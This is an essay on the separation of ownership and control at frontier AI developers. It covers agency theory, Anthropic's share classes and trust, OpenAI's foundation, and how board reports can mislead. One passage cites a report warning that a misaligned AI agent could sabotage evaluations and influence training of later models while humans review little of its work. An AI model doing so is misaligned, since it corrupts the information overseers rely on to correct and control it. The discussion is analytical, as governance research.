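# Separation of Ownership and Control in the Governance of AI Developers

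## Why the people who control a company may not know what it is doing

In most large companies, the people who put up the money do not run the business, an arrangement that economists and lawyers call the separation of ownership and control. Marks (1999), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, defines it as shareholders having little or no direct control over what managers decide. He attributes it to a collective action problem: when thousands of people each own a small part of a company, hardly any of them gains enough from monitoring it to justify the effort. The arrangement survives because a hierarchy can make some decisions better than a market can, and because investors can back a business that they lack the skill to run. But it also creates an information asymmetry, in which managers know relevant facts that the owners do not and may have their own reasons for how they use them.

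Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have the same basic parts as other companies and start with the same problem.

Shareholders vote on only a few matters. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) lists the usual ones: board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers, and new issues of stock. Nearly everything else goes to the board of directors, which hires, pays and dismisses the top executives and approves and reviews major policies. Outside directors, who have no management job at the company, often hold a majority of the seats, and most of them make their living running other organizations. Executives run the company between board meetings and delegate most of the work to staff, who at an AI developer include the researchers and engineers who build and test the systems. Typically a researcher decides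 how to run a test and an executive decides whether the result is good enough to go ahead, and the directors may not hear of either decision. A company's charter can change this division of authority, and some AI developers have changed it considerably, for instance by giving a trust the power to elect directors.

### Owners who stopped managing

Adam Smith described the problem in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, when the big companies were joint-stock trading ventures. He wrote that most of their shareholders did not claim to understand the business and were content with whatever dividend the directors thought proper. Because the directors were managing "other people's money", he expected "negligence and profusion". *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) uses this passage as its epigraph. One of Smith's examples was the South Sea Company, which sent out eight whaling voyages,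 only one of which made money, and lost more than £237,000 overall. He blamed the failure of its trade with the Spanish West Indies mainly on the company's own agents, some of whom had reportedly made great fortunes in a single year. The shareholders knew little about what the directors did, and the directors in London presumably knew little about what these agents were doing.

In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who had the power to choose the board. He classed 44% of them, with 58% of the group's wealth, as under "management control", meaning that no shareholder owned enough to dominate and the existing managers in effect picked their own successors. A person or small group owned half or more of the stock in only 11% of the companies. At the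 Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder held 0.34% of the shares and the top twenty together held 2.7%.

Managers kept control through the proxy, a form on which shareholders sign over their votes instead of attending the annual meeting. The sitting management chose the committee that received the proxies. Whether a small shareholder signed or declined to vote made no difference, and even a very large one had to fight. When John D. Rockefeller Jr. wanted to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929, he held 14.5% of the voting stock, but the chairman refused to let him use the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller won with 59% of the outstanding votes, after an expensive campaign that both sides had expected to win. Means acknowledged that many of his classifications were careful guesses (he had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies),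 and business historians have since argued over how uniform the pattern was.

Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle made the finding famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They compared the investor, who gives up the direction of his wealth, to the independent worker who gave up the direction of his labour by going into a factory. The investor may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

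### Holding votes and running the work

Means used "control" for the actual power to select the board. He distinguished it from ownership, which is having an interest in the enterprise, and from management, which is acting for it. In ordinary speech, though, the person who controls a project is the one running it, so the word causes a good deal of confusion here.

"Control rights" is the better name for the legal powers to vote, to appoint or remove directors, and to approve decisions. "Day-to-day control" is the practical power of the executives and staff who run the work and choose what to do next. Someone can hold every control right in a company without knowing what its staff are doing.

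For AI developers, this lack of knowledge matters more than how widely the shares are spread. A developer may have a few very large investors, or trustees who choose its directors, and Means would probably not have classified either case as management control. These investors and trustees have real voting power, but concentrated ownership does not by itself help them interpret a safety test.

### Acting through someone who knows more

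Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as one in which a principal engages an agent to act on the principal's behalf and gives the agent some power to decide. The agency problem is the difficulty of getting that agent, who knows more than the principal, to act as the principal would want. They divide its cost, which cannot be reduced to zero, into monitoring, bonding and a residual loss. Suppose a board worries that its executives will release an AI system too early. The board can pay an outside firm to test the system, which is monitoring. The executives might agree to forfeit a bonus if they skip a test, which is bonding. The residual loss is the remaining difference between what the executives decide and what would have served the board best.

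The residual loss covers only what the principal loses, so it leaves out injuries that an AI system causes to people who own no shares. Shareholders and executives could therefore settle on terms that suit both and still leave everyone else exposed. Jensen and Meckling also say that the problem recurs at every level of a firm, since a chief executive cannot perfectly control the division heads either. They do not analyze those lower levels, where much of the difficulty at an AI developer lies, because the contracts there are more varied and less explicit.

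Fama and Jensen argue that companies with this defect survive because they split each decision among different people. A decision has four steps. When a company releases an AI system, for example, a research team proposes the release (initiation), the board or a committee approves it (ratification), the team carries it out (implementation), and somebody measures how it went and sets rewards accordingly (monitoring). Proposing and carrying out usually belong together because both need what Fama and Jensen call specific information, which is detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. Approval and monitoring should lie with somebody else, so that nobody has exclusive control over both pairs of steps in the same decision.

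Approving decisions also requires knowledge. Fama and Jensen recognize this and describe several arrangements that help. Top managers sit on the board alongside outsiders. Colleagues watch each other and report what they see upward. Outside directors have reputations to protect. If all of that fails, a buyer can take over the company and replace the board. Of these arrangements, takeovers work least well for AI developers. They depend on a share price that reflects expected cash flows, and a danger to the public that never costs the company money would not affect that price. Where a trust elects the directors, buying the shares also may not give the buyer control of the board.

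Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, show how someone can keep the right to decide and still lose the decision. Formal authority is that right. Real authority is effective control over what happens, and it goes to whoever has the information. In their model a principal (a board, say) can overrule an agent (the management) whenever it likes. The board learns what the available projects are worth with probability E and the management does so with probability e, and finding out costs each of them effort. An informed board picks its favourite project, worth B. An uninformed board accepts whatever an informed management proposes, and this is worth αB on average, where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how well the management's favourite suits the board. Before the cost of its own effort, the board can expect

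EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose, for illustration, that the board learns enough to judge one proposal in ten (E = 0.1), the management is well informed nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and α is 0.6. Then the board makes its own choice in 10% of cases and approves the management's choice in 81%. In the other 9%, nobody knows enough and nothing happens. The board has full formal authority in every case. Yet in the simplest version of the model, where the management's favourite either suits the board perfectly or is worth nothing to it, the board approves something worthless to it in about 32% of all cases.

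Even a diligent board may not know what the company is doing, because investigating takes time and effort and is less worthwhile the more capable and better aligned management is. Supervision also does some harm, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole find that it is always optimal to give a superior more subordinates than the effort of supervising them would justify, because the overload makes the superior's promise not to interfere believable. This is a serious argument against asking directors to check everything, but it assumes that α is positive, meaning that the agent's favourite project does the principal some good on average. That may be false when a decision could do enormous harm. If it is false, a board does better to reject a proposal it does not understand.

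How closely a head office needs to supervise a business also depends on how easily it can measure the results. Aghion and Tirole cite the historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s. The head office managed mature businesses through budgets and bonuses, but involved itself closely in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where monetary incentives were harder to design. Safety at an AI developer is also hard to measure, so by the same reasoning the board should be closely involved in it.

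### The chain at an AI developer

An AI developer makes models, which are computer programs that get their abilities from training on large amounts of data. Developers have to find out what a model can do after training it, because they do not write its behaviour line by line. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to proceed. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company, whether before its release or without releasing it at all. For example, staff may use a model to write the company's own code well before customers have access to the model.

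Investors learn about all this only if researchers tell executives, executives tell the board, and the board tells investors.

**Investors and the board.** Here the parties differ in aims as well as in knowledge. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic raise funds from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice. An investor who sees a release slip by three months cannot easily tell whether the directors found a danger or the company is badly run. Having many investors may not help. In Aghion and Tirole's model each of n equal owners gets only 1/n of the benefit of investigating but bears the whole cost of their own effort, so each is tempted to leave it to the others. (If the cost of effort rises steeply enough, many people each looking a little can still beat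 one person looking hard.)

**The board and executives.** Directors depend heavily on executives for information, and even a promise to report can be weaker than it looks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they have an established system for reporting risk data to senior management and the board. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, scores 50% on that item for promising internal reports on evaluations of its most advanced models at least once every six months. The reports go to an executive committee and a "Frontier AI Governance Board", whose members are the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel, all company officers judging by their titles. The promise does not mention the board of directors, though a reader skimming the framework could mistake the governance board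 for it. Directors who are informed may still lack the power to act. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce got him reinstated, as the *Harvard Law Review* recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*.

**Executives and researchers.** A chief executive can order a release but is unlikely to rerun the evaluations. The testing team chooses which tests to run, how hard to try, and whether to mention an odd result, and it writes little of this down. If an engineer spends a weekend watching a training run go wrong, what they learn will probably be left out of the summary executives see, even if the engineer isn't hiding anything.

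A board that understood its own company perfectly would still see only part of what happens to its models, since some of it happens outside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes frontier AI as having no single centre of control, because no one organisation holds the model, the computing power, the applications and the deployment together. It proposes that laboratories publish a governance map and a register of decisions.

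### What widens the gaps

Directors with other jobs have little time for the board. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have time only to rubber-stamp the annual report. Rapid releases repeatedly put a board in that position. If a company reported only at the minimum rate that G42 promises, it could train a model, deploy it internally and start on its successor between reports. Internal deployment is especially hard to oversee because there is no launch date to prompt anyone to consult the board.

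The evidence is also specialised. While a director of a supermarket chain can walk into a shop, a director of an AI developer gets evaluation results. A low score on a dangerous task might mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Telling these apart takes the kind of knowledge that Fama and Jensen call costly to transfer. Secrecy also removes some of the usual substitutes for expertise. A developer has good reasons to keep its methods from rivals and thieves, and one way is to limit which employees may see them. But this leaves fewer colleagues able to notice a mistake, and outsiders who might have caught it have nothing to examine.

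In an ordinary business, bad management eventually shows up in the accounts, where the owners can see it. Harm from AI may not, because it can fall on people who never dealt with the developer. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage, while the developer's revenue may keep rising. Lawsuits and regulation can make the company pay for part of the damage, but probably not all of it. Investors therefore have less reason to look for such harm, and directors cannot take good financial results as a sign that all is well.

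The newest cause is that AI systems now do much of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. The 26% is Anthropic's own estimate, based on ratings from its own models, and it covers work under human supervision. It is not an industry average. People review less than 0.01% of what such agents do inside AI companies, and automated monitors handle most of the rest. The chain of reporting used to end with a person who had done the work and could answer questions about it. A researcher who gives an agent a task and later reads its summary is in much the same position as a director reading a board paper. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also warns that a misaligned agent, one with aims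 its developer did not intend, could influence the training of later models and sabotage evaluations. False information would then enter at the bottom of the chain, and researchers, executives and directors could each pass it upwards in good faith.

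## Finding out who can decide: votes, board seats and trusts

Anyone who oversees a frontier developer should first find out who holds the control rights, which are usually spread over several documents. The company's charter, which American lawyers call the certificate of incorporation, creates the classes of shares and gives each class its votes. The prospectus, which a company files before it sells shares to the public, explains those votes and warns buyers about them. Shareholders and trustees may also have signed private agreements about how they will vote, which can be hard to obtain.

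A reader of these documents needs to learn who elects the directors, who can remove the chief executive, who can change the rules, and who has only money at stake. In a company with one class of shares, the shareholders elect the board, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and both the shareholders and the board must agree to change the charter. Most of the leading AI developers work differently, and they differ a good deal from each other.

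Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most complicated arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. How well the duty to balance these interests works depends on the directors, and the share classes determine who they are.

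### Anthropic's five classes of stock

The terms are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, about three weeks before its shares began trading. In the table below, "general matters" means whatever stockholders ordinarily vote on, including mergers, shareholder proposals and the directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
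|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven co-founders, the "Founder LLC" | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
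| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Its Class T share gives it most of the board seats but no say on general matters, on which the founders hold most of the votes through their Class F share. The founders have no say on the directors who fill the trust's seats.

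The founders gained this power while the prospectus was being drafted. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares its seven drafts and finds no founder share in the first, which left control with the trust, but a later draft added one. By then the seven founders together owned an estimated tenth of the company, or about 1.4% each. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their Class A holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and shares they vote for others. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into a charitable fund, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives this as about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all.

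The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, so their total share of the general vote is above 50.1%, perhaps around 55%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce the extra votes but not the 50.1%. Issuing new Class A shares does not dilute the 50.1% either.

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside the Founder LLC, so four of them can direct the majority, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it lapses once the LLC has had fewer than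 three members for 90 days. Reuters reports that the founders' successors count as members for this purpose. If three members remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote.

### What 10% of the public shares can do

Suppose a pension fund buys 10% of Anthropic's Class A stock, which would cost it something like $100 billion. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund has

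10% × 49.9% = 4.99%.

The fund cannot vote on the trust's directors, who are meant to fill four of the seven board seats. It can vote on the other three, but the founders' 50.1% of the vote decides those elections. Even if the fund persuaded every other Class A holder to vote with it, including the founders voting their own Class A shares, it would lose by 49.9 to 50.1. Anthropic warns buyers of this in nearly those terms.

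The exception is when the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote the Class F share, for example if one abstains and the others split three against three. The Class F votes are then divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The fund's 10% would therefore carry 10% of the total vote, and a majority of Class A would win. The rule is sensible, but an investor can hardly rely on it, because it applies only while the founders are deadlocked.

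The fund could still sell its shares or go to court, but as a voter it has little more influence than Amazon or Google, whose Class N shares have no ordinary vote.

### The trust's seats, and the seventh director

NDTV Profit explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can elect and remove the directors who could. To remove him, the trustees would have to find out that something was wrong, persuade their directors or replace them, and then rely on those directors to win a board vote.

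Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes, however, that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust also has rights to information, but trustees who dislike a planned release cannot veto it themselves and have to act through the board.

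According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewrite of an Associated Press report, the trust elects three of the seven directors outright and nominates the seventh, whose appointment or removal needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. Most accounts give the trust all four seats, which is right for ordinary purposes, but HeadTopics expects the founders to control the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

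If that account is correct, the trust and the founders can each rely on three directors, and the seventh has to be acceptable to both. The trust can nominate someone independent-minded, but probably not someone the founders strongly distrust. It also cannot easily remove a seventh director who has come to side with management. This may work well for ordinary disagreements, but if the dispute is about whether to remove the chief executive, his sister would have a say in who holds the deciding vote.

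The trust was also slow to get its majority and quickly lost it. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates the majority to April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another director chosen by the trust resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, found the seat still empty on October 7, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. For at least four months, then, the trust had the right to choose most of the board but had not done so. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, whom the board supervises, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

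The trust itself has few overseers. Its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In late October, one seat was vacant and the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made his name in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the kinds of expertise that trustees should have. They may be well placed to choose directors but would be less able to tell whether a director has understood a safety evaluation.

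### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

The rules for changing a company's charter matter most when people disagree. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a board normally has to propose a charter change before the stockholders can vote on it. A trust with a reliable board majority can therefore stop the founders from rewriting the charter, and the founders can vote down any change the board proposes. The same applies to selling the company. The charter that loops examined also protected the trust's own Class T stock, which could be turned into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of other classes.

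The other way is to dissolve the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this must be approved by all seven co-founders and by a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. Any one co-founder can therefore block it, whereas electing a director ordinarily takes only four of the seven.

The effect of the second condition depends on whose votes count. If Class F counted at its usual weight, seven founders who agreed would already have 50.1% of the votes, and the shareholder vote would be a formality. The employees' Class E shares seem designed for this kind of vote. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and says that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. He also notes that Class E expires when Class F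 does.

Employees' votes could therefore be decisive. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over delaying a powerful model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold equity worth an estimated $232 billion, and a long delay could cost them a lot. Allocating votes by charitable pledge weakens their motive to oppose a delay but doesn't remove it, because a charity also gets more if the share price is high. But many employees joined because of the company's safety mission, and they may know more than the trustees about whether a model is ready. If they believed management was being reckless, they could withhold the votes the founders need.

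Some of this is hard for outsiders to check. When loops wrote, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that the trust is party to was public, and the voting agreement could in principle restrict the trust's choice of directors. Someone judging Anthropic should ask for both agreements and check what happens to the unanimity rule when a founder dies or leaves. If the rule counts only the remaining founders, it becomes easier to satisfy as their number falls.

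When the Class F share lapses, the employees lose their share, but the trust keeps its own, which never expires. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some directors in any one year. Companies used to adopt staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them.

### Partners who have money at stake and no vote

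Amazon and Google, both large investors in Anthropic, hold non-voting Class N shares that become voting stock only if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The exact size of their holdings is less clear. Court documents reported in early 2025 put Google's stake at 14%, with a ceiling of 15% and no board seat, but both companies have invested much more since. According to The Legal 500, Google agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes during the review of the prospectus, and the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to buy $42 billion. *Anthropic's S-1*, a blog post by Augment, which itself holds a position in Anthropic, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, part of which depends on milestones.

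These partners also sell Anthropic most of the computing power it runs on. thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s figures from the draft prospectus, which lists commitments of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, payable "regardless of actual usage". Commitments like these let Google put pressure on Anthropic's board without a vote. If the directors hold back a model for six months, Anthropic still owes the money and has less revenue to pay it with. An overseer should therefore read the big supply contracts as well as the charter, and ask what a delay would cost under each contract.

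Microsoft's position at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is similar on a larger scale. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the equity, more than anyone else, but could not appoint any directors. It received a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's computing provider.

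### OpenAI's foundation

The reorganisation turned OpenAI's commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and kept it under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. It does not need a majority of the shares to do so. When the reorganisation closed, the foundation held about 26%, and employees and other investors held 47%. Later share sales change these percentages but not the foundation's power to appoint directors.

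On paper, the foundation's position is stronger than that of Anthropic's trust, since it chooses the whole board and shares no seat with the founders. But its independence is more doubtful, because at the closing almost everyone on its board also sat on the Group's board. The people who could remove the Group's directors were therefore mostly those same directors. Delaware's attorney general, who supervises charities registered there, obtained some changes before she agreed not to object. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people not on the Group's board. And on questions of safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance their public purpose against shareholders' interests even on those questions.

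Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation also has a financial stake in the company. Its shares were worth roughly $130 billion in October 2025, and it gets more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The stake funds its charitable work and gives it a reason to want OpenAI to succeed commercially. That incentive may lead a controller to approve a dangerous release, but a controller with no stake may not care enough about ruining a good business.

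Altman's return in 2023 is a reminder that appointment rights tell an overseer who may decide, and much less about who would win.

### Founders and parent companies in charge

Three other big developers have simpler structures. At Meta, each of Mark Zuckerberg's Class B shares carries ten votes, which gave him about 61% of the votes in 2025 with around 13% of the stock. He is chief executive and chairman. The board could legally dismiss him, but he could then replace the board. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. Meta resisted, and the activists could not win a vote against Zuckerberg's majority, whatever the merits of their proposals. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns, according to Reuters.

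In October 2026 Meta announced a dividend of new non-voting Class C shares, which would let Zuckerberg sell or give away stock without losing control of the company. A shareholder sued within a week. The Legal 500 expects the suit to fail because the charter already gave Zuckerberg his votes.

SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, gave Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June. Understanding how xAI's models are governed therefore requires reading SpaceX's charter. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held a little over half of the votes in 2025. Neither of them runs Alphabet, so voting control is at least separate from the chief executive's job. Alphabet can dismiss DeepMind's leaders. They spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure after Google bought the company in 2014,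 but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

Anthropic's founders share the kind of power over general matters that Zuckerberg holds alone at Meta. Anthropic differs from Meta in the trust's power over its board, which is why the consent rule for the seventh director deserves so much attention.

### Whether to keep investors out

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to explain what these structures are for. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner, he says, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh factors other than price. That freedom means little if shareholders can vote them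 out, so Anthropic and OpenAI have also taken the choice of directors away from investors.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the underlying problem "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Suppose shares in a company trade at $100 while it avoids some harmful but profitable practice, and a bidder who would adopt the practice offers $110. A small shareholder who hates the practice will probably still sell, because her choice won't affect whether the bid succeeds and selling gets her an extra $10 a share. If everyone reasons like this, the bidder wins, even though most shareholders would have voted against the practice. Hart and Zingales recommend giving shareholders a vote on such policies.

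Anthropic's structure takes the decision away from shareholders. This blocks a takeover, since a bidder who bought every Class A share would get at most 49.9% of the vote and three-sevenths of the board. But drift can still have other causes. The *Harvard Law Review*, which applies the idea to AI developers, emphasizes the role of partners and staff, the two groups that brought Altman back to OpenAI. Competition also puts direct pressure on the founders. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help improve their successors, and it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If so, its founders could feel they had no choice but to keep pace, even if they held every vote in the company.

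Anthropic replies by pointing to profits it has passed up. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and chose not to develop image and video generation. The Mythos restriction is reasonable evidence, since customers would have paid for the model, but it predates the Class F share and so cannot show that founder control was necessary. The decision not to develop image and video generation is weaker evidence. According to the filing, as quoted by Reuters, that decision freed computing power for research and safety, and a company short of computing power might have made the same choice for commercial reasons.

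Investors have done well under similar arrangements. Technology companies that went public with two classes of stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. The extra votes may not have caused the difference, because the founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control.

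A second objection is that the founders are accountable to nobody. Outsiders can check a company's profit, but Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, worries that leaders surrounded by people who believe in their work may not ask the right questions about it. Anthropic's prospectus calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which may be right, and power is safer shared among seven people than held by one. But the founders have worked together for years, they left OpenAI together, and two of them are siblings, so it would be unwise to treat their opinions as independent, and the real check on them is the trust.

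The opposite worry is that people whom investors cannot remove will sacrifice too much profit. Fried and Reiter call this Ben & Jerry's risk, after the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. The sale agreement left Ben & Jerry's with an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever in protest, so Unilever's shareholders paid for a political decision they had not made and could not reverse by a vote. An AI developer's directors could do the same with far more money at stake, for instance by refusing a class of customers on ideological grounds and calling this safety.

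The outcome was less alarming for investors. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, the ice cream stayed on sale, and the independent board's lawsuit ended in a settlement. The board had authority over the mission but did not control the assets, which belonged to Unilever. Trustees who choose an AI company's directors but have no staff, computers or models of their own are in a similar position.

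Anthropic can also say that its investors knew the voting terms, which are on the cover of the prospectus. Buyers who disliked the terms could pay less for the shares, and The Legal 500 considers that a fair bargain. This is a good answer to concerns about shareholders, but not to concerns about the public, which never agreed to the terms.

The power to dissolve the trust reassures investors who fear that the trustees will overreach. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried clients in 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. That promise would be harder to keep if nobody could remove the trust. But for anyone who fears that the company will drift from its mission, the same power is the weakest point in the structure. It would be most useful to the founders when the trustees were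 blocking something that founders, staff and shareholders all badly wanted, which is when a trust with no financial stake is supposed to resist. Requiring all seven founders to agree is a compromise between the two fears. How well it protects the public depends on whether at least one founder would side with the trustees against the other six.

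## How reports to a board mislead, even when nobody lies

A trustee or director deciding whether to block a release usually reads a report written by people who want to go ahead. The report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Economists have identified several ways this happens, and developers' own disclosures in 2026 revealed others. Most leave traces that a director without technical training can look for.

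### Why reports come in a few broad categories

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed sender can get across to a receiver who makes the decision, when the two want somewhat different things. Talk costs nothing in their model and the receiver cannot check it. They found that the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, repaired a mistake in one of the proofs, but the theorem was correct.)

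Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only management knows it. The board chooses how widely to release the model, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the release level to match the safety level. Management wants the release level to be 0.1 higher than that. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the release level chosen and the one it wanted.

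Exact reports cannot last under these conditions. If the board believed them, management would report 0.6 for a model at 0.5 and get the release it wanted. The board would start subtracting 0.1, management would add more, and soon the board could learn nothing from the number.

Two broad categories can last. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, gives the rule for the boundaries between categories. Each boundary equals twice the previous one, minus the one before that, plus four times the bias, which is the 0.1 that separates the two sides. With a single boundary t between 0 and 1, this gives

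1 = 2t − 0 + 4 × 0.1, so t = 0.3.

Management reports "low" if safety is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The board then chooses a release at the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. If safety is exactly 0.3, management would like a release of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. Management prefers the smaller release when safety is below 0.3 and the larger one when it is above, so the board can believe both reports. A third category is impossible because the first boundary would have to be below zero.

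The good news in this example is much vaguer than the bad news, because "low" covers less than a third of the scale and "high" covers the rest. A model at 0.31 and a model at 0.99 both get a report of "high", so the board releases both at 0.65, more than twice as widely as the first model warrants.

Even so, the report cuts the board's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031. A smaller bias would allow a finer report, with three categories at a bias of 0.05 and seven at 0.01. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two categories are impossible and the board learns nothing. Management would also be better off if it could bind itself to exact reports, so information can be lost without anyone scheming, even when managers may sincerely wish the board would believe them.

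The same arithmetic also supports leaving managers alone. If the board let management choose, every release would be 0.1 too wide, and the board would lose only 0.01. But this argument holds only if the disagreement is small and an excessive release does no more damage when the model is dangerous than when it is not. A board that does not know how far management's aims differ from its own cannot calculate its loss.

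A director can check whether a risk category is too wide to be useful by reading the last ten or so release reports one after another. The category is too wide if the reports all describe very different models as low risk in much the same words. The director can also ask what result would have changed the wording. If nobody can name one, the wording probably did not depend on the results.

### What silence can mean

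Management can withhold some evidence that directors could check if they saw it, such as a signed test report. In theory, withholding it should achieve nothing, because directors would assume it was unfavourable. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers make this assumption about product information a salesman withholds, and Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

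This process is called unravelling. Suppose test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a board that hears nothing assumes an average score of 0.5. Management will then disclose any score above 0.5. The board realises this and takes silence to mean an average of 0.25, so management discloses any score above 0.25 too. The same reasoning repeats until only the worst score stays hidden, so a sceptical board can learn the score without having to demand it.

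Unravelling stops early if the board cannot tell whether management has any evidence. The economist Ronald Dye made this point in 1985, and Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate the later equation that locates the stopping point. If q is the probability that management has no result, scores are spread evenly and disclosure is free, management withholds every score below

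√q / (1 + √q).

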